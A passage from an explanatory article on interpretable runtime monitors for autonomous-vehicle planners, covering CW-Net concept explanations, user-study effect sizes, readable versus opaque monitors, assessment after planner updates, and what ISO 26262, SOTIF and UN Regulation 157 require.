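These are case reports from an early version of the planner that Tomov says had notable gaps. Those gaps made surprising behaviour easier to find. In the first of the three situations, the team used a variant of CW-Net that calculated the concepts alongside the planner without feeding them into its decision. The developers' claim that the explanations are "causally faithful" does not cover that variant.

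### How large was the effect?

The preprint also reports an online study with 120 people. Average scores with and without explanations differed by about two points (3.37 and 5.46), in favour of the explanations. The effect size, Cohen's d, divides this difference by the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (5.46 − 3.37) / standard deviation = 1.58

The standard deviation was therefore about 1.3 points. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with this spread, a randomly chosen person with explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person without them about 87% of the time. Researchers often call a d of 0.8 large, so this is a very strong effect.

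It may not carry over to the published version, which has different samples. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one published study involved 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another analysed results from 99 people, comparing those shown the concepts with those shown information about speed and steering. That is fairer than showing the other group nothing, because any extra information might help people guess what a car will do. The researchers again found that the concepts improved predictions, including in surprising events. A person was driving in this study's public-road recordings, so the participants were not watching the planner control the car.

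None of this shows that explanations prevent crashes. A person has to notice the display, read it, decide that something is wrong and act. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during two seconds of reading. The Rundown reports from the project's own web page that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a production display must avoid distracting them. In the cyclist case, the explanation was useful because the driver could prepare for the next encounter, but it would have been much less useful as a warning during the first one.

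The effect of wrong explanations should be tested separately, and *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) has a suitable design. In it, 232 people watched driving-simulator videos, each 10 to 30 seconds long. The researchers excluded three scenes in which the car drove imperfectly, so in the remaining 24 they could study errors in the explanation separately from errors in the driving. They measured comfort, reliance, satisfaction and confidence, which are mostly attitudes. A test of a monitor should also ask people to predict the car's next mistake and measure when they take over. It should compare two groups that get the same alarms, with only one group also getting the reasons. Such a study would probably need more people than CW-Net's results suggest, because an 80% chance of detecting a more typical effect of d = 0.5 requires about 64 people in each group.

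### Faithful to the planner, wrong about the road

CW-Net's concepts often describe the scene incorrectly. Kenny and colleagues count each reported concept as an alarm and report 23% precision and 77% recall.

The low precision partly reflects how rare some concepts are. Suppose a cyclist is close by in 20 of 1,000 scenes. With these figures, the network outputs "close to cyclist" about 67 times and is right about 15 times. The other 52 reports are wrong. They occur in only about 5% of the 980 scenes without a cyclist close by, but they make up about three-quarters of the "close to cyclist" reports that a person reading the display sees.

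A low score is uncertain evidence too. If the recall of 77% holds for cyclists, the network misses nearly one in four of them. The driver in the cyclist case could therefore have seen a low score because the classifier had failed, even if the planner was using cyclists correctly. Three low scores in a row would happen by chance about 1% of the time if the misses were independent. They were probably not independent, because the car approached the same cyclist on the same track each time, so the follow-up analysis was needed to establish the cause.

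The developers can reply that the scores are meant to describe the planner's reasoning. The report of the stopped vehicle by the traffic cone supports them, since it was right about the planner even though it was false about the road. But a score can affect the trajectory and still have a misleading name. In concept bottleneck models, for example, a "curved beak" score might follow other signs of the species. Similarly, if a score called "close to cyclist" mostly responds to something else, the driver gets the wrong idea even though the final stage uses the score.

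### Why this is not a monitor

CW-Net has no independent standard of safety. Its classifier works from the planner's internal summary and is trained to reproduce the planner's decisions. If the summary leaves out a cyclist, the concepts will probably leave out the cyclist too. CW-Net also has no alarm rule, so it would report the reasons for a dangerous trajectory without stopping the car from following it.

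The backup braking system in the cyclist case acted as a monitor by catching the unsafe trajectories and applying a fallback, but the driver could not tell this from the stop alone. If it had been an interpretable monitor with a display showing "planned path rejected: cyclist 9 metres ahead", the driver would have learned directly that the planner was at fault, without having to infer it from a low score. This seems to be the best argument for showing a monitor's reasons to a safety driver.

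CW-Net's drivers could use short, named reasons to correct their understanding of a car, and that finding also applies to monitors. The size of the effect may differ, because the information is different. CW-Net shows its concepts all the time, so a driver can notice a blind spot before anything goes wrong. A monitor gives a reason only when it raises an alarm. If it raises no alarm near a cyclist, the planner may have responded to him or its path may have missed him by luck.

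A passenger in a driverless car has less use for either kind of reason, since they can't take over. The reasons are more useful to engineers, who can look for patterns in hundreds of the monitor's rejections after a test drive.

### What does interpretability cost?

Few studies have compared a readable monitor with an opaque one on the same errors. The first three rows below compare the decision trees and neural networks that Gorospe and colleagues trained for emergency braking. The last row, from *Drive the Thoughts*, compares the rule-based monitor with the language-model judge that also lacked lane information, which is the fairest match available.

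| Error to detect | Readable: precision | Readable: recall | Opaque: precision | Opaque: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision in braking, radar only | 49% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Collision in braking, radio from the vehicle ahead | 91% | 79% | 89% | 92% |
| Collision in braking, radio from the vehicle ahead and the leader | 47% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Trajectory contradicts its description | 41% | 35% | 55% | 69% |

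The opaque monitor is better on both measures in the last two rows, while in the first two each monitor is better on one measure. In the first row, the tree catches 7 more collisions but raises 143 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed collision is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. However, the simulations contained far more collisions than real traffic does. If safe runs were 100 times as common, the tree would raise 14,300 more false alarms for the same 7 collisions, and a miss would have to be about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm for the tree to be the better choice.

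The loss is sometimes smaller. In Nahata and colleagues' yes-or-no test of collision risk, the single tree's F1 score was at most 0.04 below the random forest's. The colour filter in the pedestrian check lost about two percentage points on clean images but gained far more in fog. The loss seems to depend on the task and the inputs, but four rows from two studies are too few for a general rule.

Evidence from outside driving suggests that interpretability sacrifices some performance. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes a concept bottleneck model that extracts its concepts from an existing network. It did better than rival concept models at recognising bird species and skin lesions, but De Santis, one of its developers, says that black-box models still outperform it. The models compared here do the whole task, whereas a verifier only has to catch some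 of another model's errors.

Bellone, Sell and Soe, in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, consider a fully interpretable car impractical. They would use black boxes for perception and readable rules for high-level decisions such as lane changes. Interpretable monitoring instead uses black boxes for both and makes the check readable. This avoids the loss in driving performance but leaves the driving itself unexplained. Bellone and colleagues also leave open the question of how engineers might use the laws of physics to build a "validation governor" around an AI driver. The stopping-distance rules described earlier partly answer it.

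### What an assessor can do with a readable verifier

Safety assessors decide whether the evidence for a car's safety is good enough. They may work for an approval authority, a testing company or a separate department of the manufacturer. No one seems to have tested whether a readable verifier helps them do this better.

Safety assessors could start by reading the rules. In the earlier examples, they would see that Gorospe and colleagues' tree uses a 0.85-second limit, which falls between the gaps they simulated, and that Peddi and Bezzo's tree rejects a narrow band of speeds between two ranges it accepts. An assessor can ask the developer to explain such oddities before any car drives. With a neural network, the assessor would have to find the odd region by testing, and might never try the right inputs. Reading works poorly for trees with hundreds of nodes and for faults that don't show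 in the rules, such as failing to cover a danger nobody thought of.

A readable verifier also helps engineers after a missed alarm. Bellone and colleagues list four reasons a driving model's decision can differ from the best one: measurement errors, interactions the model doesn't capture, truly new circumstances, and changed operating conditions. They argue that engineers have little chance of finding and correcting such errors in a black box.

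Take the RSS rule from the earlier example, with both cars at 20 m/s and a required gap of 40.4 metres. The monitor accepts a plan to follow at 45 metres, the front car brakes hard, and the cars collide. The assessor goes through the log. If the true gap was 38 metres, perception measured it wrongly. Suppose instead that the 45 metres were correct, but the rear car, heavily loaded, braked at 3 m/s² where the rule assumed at least 4. With the lower figure,

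required gap = 10.25 + 21²/(2 × 3) − 25 = 58.8 m

so the monitor should have rejected the plan. The fault was one number. Engineers can change it and run the new rule on recorded drives to see how many more plans it would reject. If the monitor were a neural network, they could add loaded cars to its training data, but they would then have to check that retraining had not made it worse elsewhere.

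This only works if the car records what the verifier received and calculated. A log that contains only "accepted" gives the assessor no more information than a black-box monitor would.

### After an update to the planner

Developers may update a planner every few weeks, and an assessor would rather not repeat the whole assessment each time. As in the Simplex architecture, a proof that a rule prevents a certain kind of collision still holds after an update, because the proof doesn't depend on the planner. An opaque monitor that ignores the planner's internal signals has some of this advantage too. CW-Net lacks it because its classifier depends on the planner's internal layers, so a new planner would probably need a newly trained classifier.

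The monitor's measured recall does not survive. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of the plans that brake too late and 40% of those that drift out of lane. The figures are invented:

| | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that brake too late | 80 | 5 |
| Plans that drift out of lane | 20 | 20 |
| Unsafe plans caught | 84 | about 13 |
| Recall | 84% | 51% |
| Unsafe plans missed | 16 | about 12 |

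Recall has fallen from 84% to 51%, even though the verifier has not changed and the car has become safer. Assessors who looked only at recall would draw the wrong conclusion. They need to know how many plans the verifier missed and what type they were. A readable verifier makes the type easier to work out, because assessors can see which of its rules should have applied.

The assessor also has to check that the verifier still receives the right inputs. For example, if an update changed the planner's time step from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, a rule that counts steps would cover twice as much time as intended, and the assessor couldn't detect this by reading the rule alone.

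### What standards and approval rules require

Monitoring and interpretability are separate requirements, and the main standards and regulations ask for much more of the first:

| Document | Monitoring while driving | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, on faults in electronic systems | Developers must provide ways to detect and handle faults. Plausibility checks are one option. | The software architecture must be comprehensible and simple. Learned models need not be interpretable. |
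| ISO 21448 (SOTIF), on functions that are not good enough for their task | A runtime monitor is one possible way to reduce risk. Developers must also watch for new hazards after release. | No requirement for interpretable models |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Covers safety measures during operation | Explainability is one property that can support the safety argument |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | The system must check itself for failures and stop the car safely if the driver does not take over | The manufacturer must document the safety concept, but the models may be opaque |
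| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | The system must recognise failures and the limits of its operating conditions, and respond safely | As for UN Regulation 157 |

Bellone and colleagues go further and write that developers need glass-box models to comply with ISO 26262 and SOTIF. That overstates both standards, and it would make it impossible to approve the black boxes they themselves advise keeping for perception. They also cite the explainability demands of the EU's AI Act. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves vehicles mostly to separate vehicle-approval legislation, and its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to vehicles directly.

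ISO 26262 gives developers a practical reason to build a simple monitor. It lets them split a strict safety requirement between two independent parts. In the most favourable split, the monitor and fallback meet the full requirement, and the planner needs only ordinary quality management. This helps because few people know how to show that a large neural network meets the strictest level. The split is allowed only if the two parts do not fail together, and a monitor that uses the planner's own object list would have trouble meeting that condition. A small, readable monitor is easier to review and test to the strictest level, although a developer could in principle qualify an opaque one with other evidence.

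The rules on recording data do not require everything an assessor needs to trace a missed alarm. Under UN Regulation 157, the car must store events such as a request for the driver to take over or the start of an emergency manoeuvre, but it need not store the distances and speeds behind a verifier's decision. When a monitor wrongly accepts a plan, there may be no event to store, so developers who want to explain such cases have to record every verdict, including acceptances.
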